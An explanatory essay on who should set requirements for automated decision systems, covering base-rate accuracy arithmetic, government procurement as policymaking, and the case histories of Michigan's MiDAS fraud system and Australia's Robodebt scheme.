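# Who should set requirements for automated decision systems, and how leadership and procurement affect their reliability

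## What a requirement is and who can set it

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a situation, or that produces a score or flag on which a decision is based. Public agencies use these systems to identify benefit claims that look fraudulent, set hours of home care and estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Hospitals, banks and carmakers also use them. Some systems apply rules written by a programmer. Others use machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. American agencies have been automating since about 2000, often to contain costs. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020), the systems often cut or ended people's benefits without explanation, and agencies often spent millions on the software and millions more on repairing it.

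An automated decision system is only as reliable as someone has required it to be. The engineer who builds it, the manager who approves it, the organisation that buys it or a regulator may set that requirement. Who sets it matters a good deal, as illustrated by the case of Michigan's unemployment agency, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, how well, and under what conditions, in terms that someone can check. "The system shall be accurate and fair" is not a requirement, because no test could show that a vendor had violated it. A specification is the written set of requirements that a builder works to or a contract refers to.

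Software engineers use the words a little more narrowly, and their distinction explains many failures. *Gathering Requirements*, a set of 2023 lecture slides by Eunsuk Kang and Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University, separates what must come true in the world (the requirement) from what the software must do with its inputs (the specification). Assumptions about the world connect the two. Their example is Lufthansa Flight 2904, which ran off a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993. The requirement was that reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, should work only when the plane is on the ground. The software could only infer this from sensor readings, so the specification called for 6.3 tons of weight on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. On the wet runway the wheels failed to turn, and the software overrode the pilot. The software used no machine learning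 and had no bug. It met its specification, but the assumption that a landed plane has turning wheels was false. Kang and Kästner also cite a 2007 investigation by the US National Research Council that attributed only 3% of fatal software accidents to coding bugs.

### What to predict

When a system is used to judge people, someone has to settle what it should predict or decide, how well it must do so, and what happens when it makes a mistake.

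Deciding what to predict is often hard, because the outcome that matters may not be in any database. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but nobody has that data, so risk tools predict re-arrest. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) points out that arrests also reflect where police patrol and whom they stop. In an example from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, an employer wants "good employees" but has performance reviews and sales figures to work with.

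*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes in detail how people made this choice. One of the two researchers spent six months inside a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary, called "CarCorp" in the paper, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. The project manager asked for better "lead quality", which after some discussion came to mean the chance that a particular dealer would finance a particular person. The data scientists then found that they could not predict this, because few dealers shared their approval decisions. In a series of reasonable steps, the teams changed the goal to fit the data they had, including credit scores, which CarCorp held only as rough ranges and for about a tenth of its leads.

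The paper behind *FairTargetSim* (2024), a simulator for comparing definitions of what a system should predict (its target), describes how developers may take the target as given and work on data quality and accuracy, while the hiring managers and executives who might object to it do not know what it implies.

### Why "95% accurate" is not yet a requirement

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and a vendor offers a system that is "95% accurate". That phrase could mean several things. A false positive is an honest claim that the system flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim that it misses. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags. Specificity is the share of honest claims that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, which is the figure an accused person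 would care about. On a generous reading of the vendor's claim, sensitivity and specificity are both 95%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

The system flags 5,900 people and is right about 950 of them, or 16%. About five in six of the accused are honest. The reason is that honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so that 5% of the honest is a much bigger crowd than 95% of the fraudulent. In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent (the base rate),

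positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The vendor has no control over *p*. The same software would be right in 68% of its accusations at an agency where 10% of claims are fraudulent, but in fewer than 2% where the rate is 0.1%. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate when 1% of claims are fraudulent. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) gives the opposite example of a filter that labels all incoming mail as spam, which is 90% accurate but useless if 90% of the mail is spam.

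The agency can move the threshold, the score above which the system flags a claim. Suppose a stricter threshold catches only 700 of the 1,000 frauds but wrongly flags 495 honest claimants instead of 4,950. Now 59% of the accusations are right. The agency has spared 4,455 honest people and let 250 more frauds through, which is about 18 people spared for each extra fraud missed. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a false accusation does to the person accused and how much money a missed fraud costs. Someone has to decide how many people must be spared to justify missing one more fraud, because the data can't settle that.

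If nobody deliberately sets a requirement, the system's default setting takes its place. Mulligan and Bamberger write that such choices "do not have answers in data" and give the example of Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, which had a default confidence threshold of 80%. At that setting, researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union got false matches between 28 members of Congress and people in a database of arrestees. Amazon's documentation recommended a threshold of 99% or more for many law-enforcement uses. A police force that kept the default had in effect let Amazon decide how many innocent people it would match.

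A usable requirement for the fraud system might be that at least 80% of the claims it flags are fraudulent and that it flags at least half of all fraudulent claims. The agency would test this every year on a random sample of its own claims from the past year, which investigators have judged without seeing the system's scores. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, meeting the requirement takes a specificity of nearly 99.9%, compared with the vendor's 95%. The test is also expensive, because a random sample of 1,000 claims would contain only about ten frauds, so the sample has to be large. It also assumes that the investigators' verdicts are right, which is optimistic for fraud. The ICO warns that for some predictions there is no firm truth to test against.

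The tolerable number of errors also depends on what happens after one. A wrong flag does little harm if it prompts a letter asking for a payslip, but a great deal if it stops someone's rent money. So the requirement has to cover who reviews a flag, what the flagged person is told and how they can contest it. Small procedural details of the review also matter. Some jurisdictions require judges to justify on the record any departure from a risk score, and Mulligan and Bamberger note that this makes disagreeing with the software more burdensome, even where the law might prefer the judge's own view.

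### The candidates

Engineers often end up with the task by default. In a 2022 survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries, published as *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), 56% reported that project leads handled the requirements for machine-learning systems and 55% that data scientists did. Only 11% named requirements engineers, and about 17% said that nobody documented the requirements at all. (It was a convenience sample, so the percentages are rough.)

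There is a decent case for letting engineers set requirements, because they know how these systems fail. Nahar and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed people at 28 organisations. One recalled a project manager who wanted to claim the product had no false positives, which the interviewee knew was "not gonna work". But engineers often had little guidance about what was needed. Some received data and a request to predict something with high accuracy. Interviewees rarely reported any requirement beyond accuracy and data security, and only two people from the teams building models reported one about fairness. At 13 of the 28 organisations, the model was built first, and its abilities then shaped what the product had to do.

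Engineers can explain how a threshold affects 4,950 honest claimants, but they have no authority to decide whether catching 950 frauds justifies that effect. When they make such decisions anyway, they can end up writing law by accident. Calo and Citron cite Colorado's rule-based benefits system, which contained more than 900 rules that had never gone out for public comment. It ended public health insurance for breast cancer patients based on income and asset limits that no statute authorised, and it made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars.

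Managers can pay for another six months of testing or cancel a launch, so the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* has the product manager define requirements. It makes senior management responsible overall for whether the organisation can explain the system's decisions. But managers also answer for budgets and deadlines. Interviewees told Nahar and colleagues that teams shipped subpar models when time ran out. A manager responsible for both the deadline and the accuracy target can meet the deadline by lowering the target.

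Buyers know how a system will be used. A benefits agency knows who its claimants are, what its staff do with a flag and how many appeals it can hear, and it can decline the contract before signing. The Regulatory Review's *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022) adds flexibility as a reason for buyers to set requirements, since an agency can fit contract terms to each use and change them as norms and technology change.

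In Arkansas, by contrast, the human services department tried to save money in 2016 by replacing nurses' home visits with an algorithm that set disabled residents' hours of care. The software cut an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". Calo and Citron recount that officials admitted in federal court that they did not know how the system worked, and often lacked the expertise to find the errors that the residents suing them had found. In June 2026 the Federation of American Scientists reported that standard state purchasing still covers cost, vendor qualifications and compliance with existing rules, and typically lacks the capacity to assess an algorithm's risks.

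Training would help, but part of the problem is structural. Barclay and Abramson (2021), in *Identifying Roles, Requirements and Responsibilities in Trustworthy AI Systems*, describe a chain in which the professional who uses a system bears ultimate responsibility for it but relies on an integrator, who relies on a machine-learning engineer, who relies on whoever supplied the data. Each of them may have commercial or legal reasons to withhold information. Goldenfein (2019), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Decision-Making Accountability*, warns that an official who asks for a "transparent" or "fair" system without understanding the limits of those words in machine learning may give the vendor an advantage.

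Regulators can bind every vendor and buyer at once, and they have no product to launch. They are also far from any particular use, so they tend to write general requirements. The ICO requires a system that makes inferences about people to be "sufficiently statistically accurate" for its purpose and leaves the figures to each organisation. This is sensible because base rates differ, and no single number could suit both a spam filter and a fraud system. But it leaves the buyer, which may be a state such as Arkansas, to decide how accurate the system must be. More detailed rules take time. Stanford RegLab (2024), a research group that advises on government use of AI, cautioned that notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which a US agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses, can take years.

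The usual argument for letting the people a system judges help set its requirements is fairness, but they also know things that nobody else in the process knows. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores that served mainly East African Muslims from accepting food stamps, after a system that monitored transactions found signs of fraud: large purchases minutes apart, many for even dollar amounts. Mulligan and Bamberger retell a local reporter's explanation, which any of the customers could have given before the department acted. The women often shopped in groups of two or three, and ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of the pound. Many families lacked transport, so they made fewer trips and bought more each time, sometimes a whole goat for the freezer.

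Affected people can't write a specification on their own, and they are scattered, busy and unlikely to agree. Consulting them also costs money, so *The urban right to AI* (2026), on AI in city streets and squares, proposes writing participation into the purchase contract, with terms on whom to recruit, how to run the sessions and what to pay. With a fraud detector, some of the people with an interest in its design are committing fraud. That is a reason to keep some details of the scoring private, but hardly the tolerable rate of false accusations.

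### Buying software as making policy

Wisconsin bought COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of re-offending, and let judges see the scores at sentencing. A defendant named Eric Loomis took a challenge to the state's supreme court and then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. In 2017 the federal government's lawyer advised the justices not to, partly because it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". Mulligan and Bamberger, two scholars at the University of California, Berkeley, consider that admission scandalous, because whether a sentencing tool may treat men and women differently is a constitutional question and they could find no evidence that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about it. As far as they could tell, the state had left the decision to the vendor. Wisconsin also had not tested the tool on its own population, although a report to the state had stressed the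 need to do so.

Their general argument is that when an agency buys a machine-learning system, a private company makes public policy and nobody has to give reasons for it. To build such a system, someone must choose what to optimise, which variable to predict, what kind of model to use, what data to train it on and how staff will work with the output. Even the kind of model reflects assumptions about the world. PredPol, a crime-forecasting product that dozens of US police departments adopted, models crimes as setting off further crimes the way earthquakes set off aftershocks. These choices determine how an agency will treat whole classes of people. If officials made them in a written rule, American administrative law would require reasons and a record, and a court could strike down a rule that was "arbitrary and capricious". When officials buy a product instead, the law exempts the contract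 from public comment, the purchasing rules cover price and fair competition, and in general only a losing bidder can challenge the result.

The evidence that agencies know this little about their systems comes largely from a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, which Mulligan and Bamberger cite. Brauneis and Goodman filed public-records requests about six algorithmic programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. One jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could produce its algorithm and details of its development. Most had no record of even the problem the software was meant to solve. Records requests can miss thinking that officials never wrote down, but nobody can enforce a requirement that exists only in someone's memory.

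The complaint continues in *FAR from the APA*, a June 2026 commentary from the Center for Progressive Reform, which argues that federal procurement law undermines reasoned decisions by agencies. It opens with SweetREX, an economics undergraduate's AI tool that reached the US housing department while the government was trying to eliminate half of all federal rules.

If an agency had to run a full public rulemaking for every software purchase, it would buy very little software and keep its existing process, which may be worse. Human caseworkers also produce false positives, and hardly anyone measures how often. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, prefer a lighter check called prospective benchmarking, in which the agency has people decide a random set of cases by hand and compares the software's performance with theirs. This is inexpensive and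 keeps working after launch. It is good at detecting software that performs worse than staff, but it would not detect a badly chosen target, since staff and software may both be pursuing the wrong goal.

Mulligan and Bamberger would exempt inward-facing systems, such as tools for computer security or supply management, from full notice and comment. For other systems, they ask whether the system limits the discretion that officials will have in later cases, and whether it embodies a value choice that neither statute nor science dictates. They take both tests from case law. In 1974 a federal appeals court held that parole guidelines needed public input because they "cannot help but focus the decisionmaker's attention" on the listed factors, even though officials remained formally free to depart from them. In 1996 another court threw out an internal memo that had turned a rule about "appropriate"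 fencing for dangerous animals into a fixed height of eight feet. The judge reasoned that translating a general norm into a number is making policy. A fraud threshold also translates a general norm into a number. Even when the answer to both questions is yes, Mulligan and Bamberger accept procedures short of notice and comment, provided that the agency gives informed reasons and shows the public that it has made a value choice.

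This answers the objection about every purchase, but the burden is still considerable. Nearly any system that scores people will count as policy, and agencies will dispute that classification. The US tax authority has described its predictive modelling as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback, though a model that selects people for scrutiny steers officials' attention much as the parole guidelines did. Mulligan and Bamberger propose reducing the burden of each review through shared teams of technical experts who serve many agencies, published impact assessments, and software that lets staff see and contest the value choices built into it. That seems workable for a federal department but less so for a small town, and administrative law does not apply to private hospitals or carmakers.

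### Means of enforcement

Whoever sets a requirement needs a way to enforce it. Contract terms let a buyer withhold payment or end the contract when a vendor misses a stated figure. Coglianese and Lampmann's *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability* recommends that governments also use them to secure audits, impact statements and data protection. A system must pass an acceptance test before the buyer accepts or pays for it. The ICO's *Statistical accuracy* recommends writing down minimum success criteria and error tolerances, then running the system in "ghost mode", where its outputs affect nobody. At sign-off, a named person records their decision to accept the remaining risk and put the system into use. Independent validation is testing by people who neither built the system nor gain from its approval. An audit checks a system already in use and can detect drift as the population changes.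 Finally, liability lets a court or regulator make someone pay for the harm or order the system shut off, as a federal court did in Arkansas after severely disabled people had spent hours alone without food, a toilet or medicine.

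## How Michigan's unemployment agency specified its fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system to accuse people of fraud, fine them and seize their tax refunds and wages, often without staff looking at the case. The state later re-examined some of these accusations and found that 93% of those were wrong. The system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), followed "logic trees", which are chains of if-then rules, and used no machine learning. The agency supplied the rules.

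Unusually, there is a sworn record of where those rules came from. Five claimants sued the officials and contractors behind MiDAS, and Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out the evidence in two rulings, the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* (December 2020) and the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (March 2021). Lawson issued both without a trial, to decide whether the claims could go forward, and they do not resolve disagreements between witnesses.

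### What the state asked for

After the 2008 recession, the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Auditors thought its staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud. The news outlet Bridge Michigan reported that this reluctance may have led to between $158 million and $278 million in overpayments over three years. The top priority in the agency's 2010 request for bids was to "reduce the costs of operations".

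CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting company, helped the state write that request. It also studied the agency's fraud work, recommended changes, and then ran the office that managed the project's schedule and budget. FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its off-the-shelf product GenTax. *Outsourced & Automated* (Fergusson, 2023) puts FAST's price at $47 million, while Bridge Michigan gives $52 million for the system. The claimants also sued SAS Institute, a maker of analytics software, which is listed as a defendant in the court's 2018 *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* but had left the case by the 2020 ruling.

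The request for bids required the system to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". When someone failed to answer a questionnaire, the system also had to issue a decision automatically from whatever information the agency had. Both requirements can be checked, but none of the contract terms Lawson quotes specifies what share of fraud findings had to be correct.

MiDAS succeeded immediately at raising money. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency recaptured $63 million in the first quarter of use, up from $31 million in the quarter before. The state had cut more than 500 agency jobs in 2013, which left fewer people to notice mistakes.

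### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, drew benefits from March to June 2014. MiDAS searched for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and what claimants had told the agency. It determined that Cole had earned $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks from early April to late June.

Cole argued that this figure came from "income spreading", in which the agency took a total and divided it evenly over a period. Suppose someone is out of work for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then finds a job and earns $9,100 in the other seven. Spread evenly, that is $700 a week, so the person appears to have concealed work during the six weeks they honestly claimed benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes in much the same way. A steady wage would also produce identical weekly figures, so they do not prove spreading, but Lawson accepted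 them as evidence of it. In the 2021 ruling, Lawson described income spreading as "falsified evidence".

On 12 February 2015, more than seven months after Cole's benefits ended, MiDAS placed a questionnaire in her online account and sent an email telling her to check it. People who had chosen email had 10 days to answer, and people who used postal mail had 14. The form mentioned "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" without explaining what the agency suspected. It warned that the agency would decide on "available information" if nobody replied, but not that silence would itself count as fraud. The agency's older forms had stated the grounds for suspicion. Hyon Pak, one of the five claimants, had received and answered those forms, and Lawson dismissed Pak's claim partly for that reason.

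Cole did not reply, and on 26 February MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. Her file shows that the case went from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, and it labels these changes "batch", which means they were automatic.

A reply might not have helped, because fraud meant misleading the agency on purpose and MiDAS could not determine intent. It treated certain multiple-choice answers as proof of intentional fraud, even when the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. According to Bridge Michigan, the answer "I needed the money" could lead to an accusation as late as March 2020.

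The system calculated that the agency had overpaid Cole by $362 a week, or $4,706 in all. State law added a penalty of twice the overpayment if it was under $500 and four times the overpayment otherwise, so MiDAS charged Cole a further $18,824. The law professor Rachael Kohl, who represented many accused claimants, says the fourfold penalty was by far the highest in the country. In *Automated Stategraft*, she adds that the legislature later reduced it to 100% of the overpayment.

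The accused then received two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a list of overpayments. They had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. If no appeal arrived, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then intercepted state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the amount demanded, the agency garnished wages.

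Cole says she learned of all this from a bill that came by mail in the summer of 2016, but someone had frequently logged in to her account. She was also not clearly falsely accused, because she admitted fraud in a 2017 settlement with the agency. Lawson let her claim continue, reasoning that people who wrongly received benefits still have a right to a fair process.

### How many accusations were false

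In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the automated system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that a state review of some of them had found 93% wrong. The claimants' complaint put the number reviewed at over 20,000. That fits a January 2017 Detroit Free Press article, cited by Carr, about the agency reviewing 31,000 more cases. Subtracting those from the total would leave roughly 22,600 in the first batch. About 21,000 of those would be false, which explains the headlines about 20,000 false accusations. In terms of the earlier base-rate example, a MiDAS accusation had a positive predictive value of 7% among the cases reviewed.

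Other totals come from extending this result or from counting something else. Applying 93% to all 53,633 cases gives about 50,000, the number in the Free Press headline. Kohl reports over 60,000 findings and 40,000 people wrongly accused. One person could receive several findings. Cole had two, Kristen Mendyk three and Pak four. Some counts may also include cases in which staff took part.

Kohl applies the 93% rate to all 60,000 findings, which is more than the review can support. The state may have started with cases that looked especially doubtful, and none of these accounts describes how it chose them. In 2019 a federal appeals court relied on the 93% figure as a finding by the state's Auditor General. Later that year the claimants' lawyer conceded that the state had never produced such a report and that the number came from news articles. The figure is still good evidence that most of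 the reviewed accusations were false, though poor evidence of the exact error rate for the whole period.

The agency could have seen from the number of accusations alone that something was wrong. A memo quoted by Metro Times recorded nearly 27,000 fraud cases by the year after the launch. Kohl writes that MiDAS handled more fraud cases in two years than the agency had in either of the two preceding decades.

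### Who chose each rule

The court record allows a fairly precise answer for the rules that did the most damage.

| Rule | Who proposed it | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide cases without staff | The request for bids, which CSG helped write; CSG's separate fraud report wanted an examiner to review each decision | The agency |
| Spread income evenly over weeks | CSG | The agency |
| Treat silence as fraud | The request for bids called for automatic decisions after no reply; CSG urged the agency to stress that its policy allowed a fraud finding | The agency, in its logic trees |
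| Leave the accusation off the questionnaire | Agency staff, against CSG's advice; witnesses disagree on whether FAST employees helped with the wording | The agency's director |
| Charge up to four times the overpayment | The state legislature | The state legislature |

CSG told the agency to "reverse the current Agency culture" of reluctance to find fraud, and to remove questionnaire answers that tended to clear people, such as saying that an overpayment was a mistake. But it also recommended telling claimants what the agency suspected and how much they might owe. CSG wanted to keep an examiner, who would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer, much as some judges must justify departing from a risk score. Even that limited review would have been better than none. The agency adopted the advice that produced more fraud findings and ignored most of the advice that would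 have protected the accused.

Many people at the agency had a chance to object to a draft form, which went from a working team to its head, Susan Easton, then to the legal department, the policy group under Stephen Geskey, and finally the director. Easton could not recall whether anyone had discussed due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property. Geskey, a lawyer, had been the agency's director while the state was soliciting bids for MiDAS. Geskey testified to repeatedly recommending against the fraud logic trees, without success, because a finding needed substantial evidence. But Geskey did not check whether certain forms were legally sufficient.

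Only the director could order a change. Sharon Moffet-Massey became director in April 2014, six months after the launch, and the forms carried her name under the words "authorized by". She turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was labeling matters such as late filing as fraud. A month later she was still telling the US Department of Labor that she knew of no rule against automatic findings. That November the department formally determined that they had violated federal regulations.

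Turning off the automation did not by itself fix the rules, because agency examiners used the same logic trees when they decided cases. In the file of another claimant, Michelle Davison, employees' names appear beside every step but one in the relevant period. Davison never answered a questionnaire sent to an old address, and the agency found fraud. Examiners had to find fraud whenever a form was not returned, so their involvement did little to protect claimants.

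### "It did what the state asked"

Kohl reports that FAST said MiDAS was working as the state intended and that officials asked to turn it off only after it became an issue in the newspapers. In court, the company argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith.

This defence is stronger than it sounds, because much of what the court record describes is software carrying out its instructions, although Fergusson blames the false accusations on "errors in the design of the system" and Kohl writes of programming errors. Moffet-Massey testified that, apart from some hiccups, "it did what we thought it was to do." The agency's project leader, Clayton Tierney, said the agency alone controlled the logic trees. Even Lawson found FAST's arguments about who had caused the harm more compelling than CSG's, because FAST may have had little say over the policies.

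Lawson nevertheless refused to dismiss the claims against either company. The ruling quotes an earlier court's remark that "just following orders" has not been a respected defence since the Second World War. FAST had also told the state in its paperwork that its product would comply with Michigan's unemployment law and with federal law. Michigan law required the agency to designate "representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts, and Lawson considered it clear that a computer program was not one. On that reading, MiDAS met its specification's requirement for automation but failed the requirement for legality, which was as untestable as "the system shall be accurate and fair".

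It is a lot to expect FAST, a software company, to have second-guessed a state agency about the agency's own law and refused the job in 2011, given that appeals judges disagreed about the law in 2023. That year a federal appeals court ruled for two officials, Moffet-Massey and Geskey, because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated any clearly established law, according to Justia's summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The panel was divided, with separate opinions by Sutton and Batchelder (2023) in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. Sutton, writing for the majority, began by observing that the software had targeted the claimants but had not immediately deprived them of any benefits. The decision concerned whether the two officials could be made to pay damages, and it is not evidence that the system was accurate.

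FAST could have raised a simpler objection that required no legal expertise. A program that receives no information about intent cannot determine whether someone lied on purpose. Any engineer who coded the logic trees could have seen this, put it in writing, and asked the agency to test the rules on a few hundred old cases that examiners had already investigated. The test would have cost little compared with a $47 million contract. Objecting might not have changed anything, given what happened to Geskey's warnings, and a company that refused outright would probably have lost the work to a competitor. Builders should have a duty to object, but only the agency could decide what counted as proof of fraud.

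### After the shutdown

In a separate lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and to review its fraud findings. The legislature prohibited findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Bridge Michigan reports that the state refunded nearly $21 million in 2017. In January 2024 a Michigan court approved a further $20 million settlement in a third case, *Bauserman*, for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each. Kohl wrote that year that the agency was still garnishing the wages of some people who had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal, and that it regarded the findings against them as final.

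After the scandal, the state extended FAST's contract year by year, including a $4.28 million extension in the autumn of 2019. When the pandemic arrived the following spring, the system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud and froze payments for weeks or months. This time there was real fraud, as criminal rings were filing claims in other people's names. The state asked FAST for more than 150 program changes. Steve Gray, who had helped expose the false accusations as an advocate for claimants, was by then running the agency. He told Bridge Michigan that MiDAS "definitely needs an overhaul" but conceded that the state could not replace FAST when the contract ran out that August.

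The agency chose a replacement system in 2022. Government Technology's *Michigan Taps Vendor to Overhaul Embattled UI System* reported that Deloitte, a consulting firm, had won the ten-year, $78 million contract over four other bidders, including FAST. The agency planned to have the new system, called uFACTS, in place by 2025, with a dedicated process for investigating suspected fraud. Deloitte already supplied uFACTS to several other states, and Fergusson wrote in September 2023 that it could in some cases reject an application without human review. Two months later, the US Department of Labor issued guidance that, as Kohl describes it, prevents states from letting such systems make determinations on their own.

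## How senior officials kept an unlawful rule in Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. The scheme used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. A computer took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. The online system around this calculation had many bugs, but the calculation itself ran as designed. The requirement to average income was wrong, because Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Michigan's MiDAS apparently spread income in much the same way, but Australian officials had received written legal advice against doing so before they began.

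Two inquiries have since questioned those officials. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Australia's federal corruption investigator. That investigator's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), gave findings on the six in March. The two inquiries agree almost entirely about the rule but disagree about several people's honesty.

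### Dividing a year by 26

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing in the other 13. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, and truthfully reports an income of zero. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year. Her average income over the 26 fortnights is $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed $13,000 while she was on benefits.

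Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, she would receive $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200. An income of $1,000 would therefore cut her payment by $400. Over 13 fortnights, Robodebt would calculate a debt of $5,200 that she does not owe, and it could add a 10% penalty, for a total of $5,720.

Averaging also understates her income by $1,000 in each fortnight she worked, but she was not claiming benefits then, so she gets no credit for it. Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight would have the same yearly total, and for that person the averaged figure would be right. Nobody could distinguish the two people using only the tax data. Peter Whiteford, who reported to the Royal Commission on the method, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

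Averaging had a legitimate use. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used it, and usually only with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's income was steady, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, went on to run Robodebt without that evidence, even though its own analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Some of those differences may have been small.

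### Who had to prove what

For years Human Services had compared tax records with the income that recipients reported, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Each year the department chose about 20,000 files that looked most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the two figures still did not agree, required the employer to give details of what it had paid. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Robodebt was instead to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, with as little work by staff as possible.

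The recipient now received a letter asking them to go online and explain the employer's figure. If they did not reply, agreed with the figure, or gave an explanation that did not satisfy the department, the computer averaged the figure and raised a debt. Someone who truthfully confirmed having earned $26,000 that year got no warning that the department would use the answer against them.

Disproving a debt could be very hard. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the reviews went back about five years, and some employers had since closed. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. Many letters went to people who had stopped claiming long before and might have moved. An unanswered letter is at least as likely to mean a wrong address as hidden income, but the department treated it as grounds for a debt and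 then sent debt collectors or took the person's tax refund.

Officials later defended averaging as a "last resort", but the department could have predicted that it would be the usual method, because about 60% of people did not respond in trials in 2015. According to the department's own figures, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of the people it had put through the online system, had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017.

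### The advice that did not reach Cabinet

The plan came from the compliance branch of Human Services, which was under pressure to carry out more reviews. In June 2014 the branch wrote that legislation was no barrier, citing a section of the Social Security Act that allows a form of averaging only in specific circumstances. The officials responsible were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at the time that the plan was unlawful.

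The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, had the relevant expertise. Its staff met the Human Services team in October 2014, without an agenda or minutes. Its lawyers then advised that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", and its policy staff added that the amounts might be wrong. The Attorney-General's Department notes that this advice could have ended the proposal, but Human Services sped up work on it.

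In January 2015 an official strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of Social Services, against the plan. Wilson later agreed that the legal advice he described was "unequivocal". When her department sent its objections to Human Services, Mark Withnell, the general manager in charge of payment integrity there, passed them to two colleagues with the words "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed any mention of averaging or a need for new legislation from the draft brief for ministers. Social Services got a warning about legislation restored, but the final text did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the brief on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes to the law.

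Eleven days later, a draft of the Cabinet proposal said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015.

The departments could have asked parliament to legalise averaging. That would have meant retrospectively changing the terms on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition. The proposal still included 866,857 reviews and projected gross savings of $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 a review. Given those figures, Holmes thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had fundamentally changed.

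Social Services was in the best position to stop it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging, while knowing and intending that it would. Wilson accepted that assurance, though she could have asked how Human Services expected to find a billion dollars without averaging. The Royal Commission concluded that she avoided enquiring too closely because Human Services resisted her department's advice and the minister wanted the measure. Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (top official) of Human Services, admitted that the proposal was apt to mislead Cabinet and called her failure to correct it an "oversight". The Royal Commission rejected that explanation, though the National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared her of corruption.

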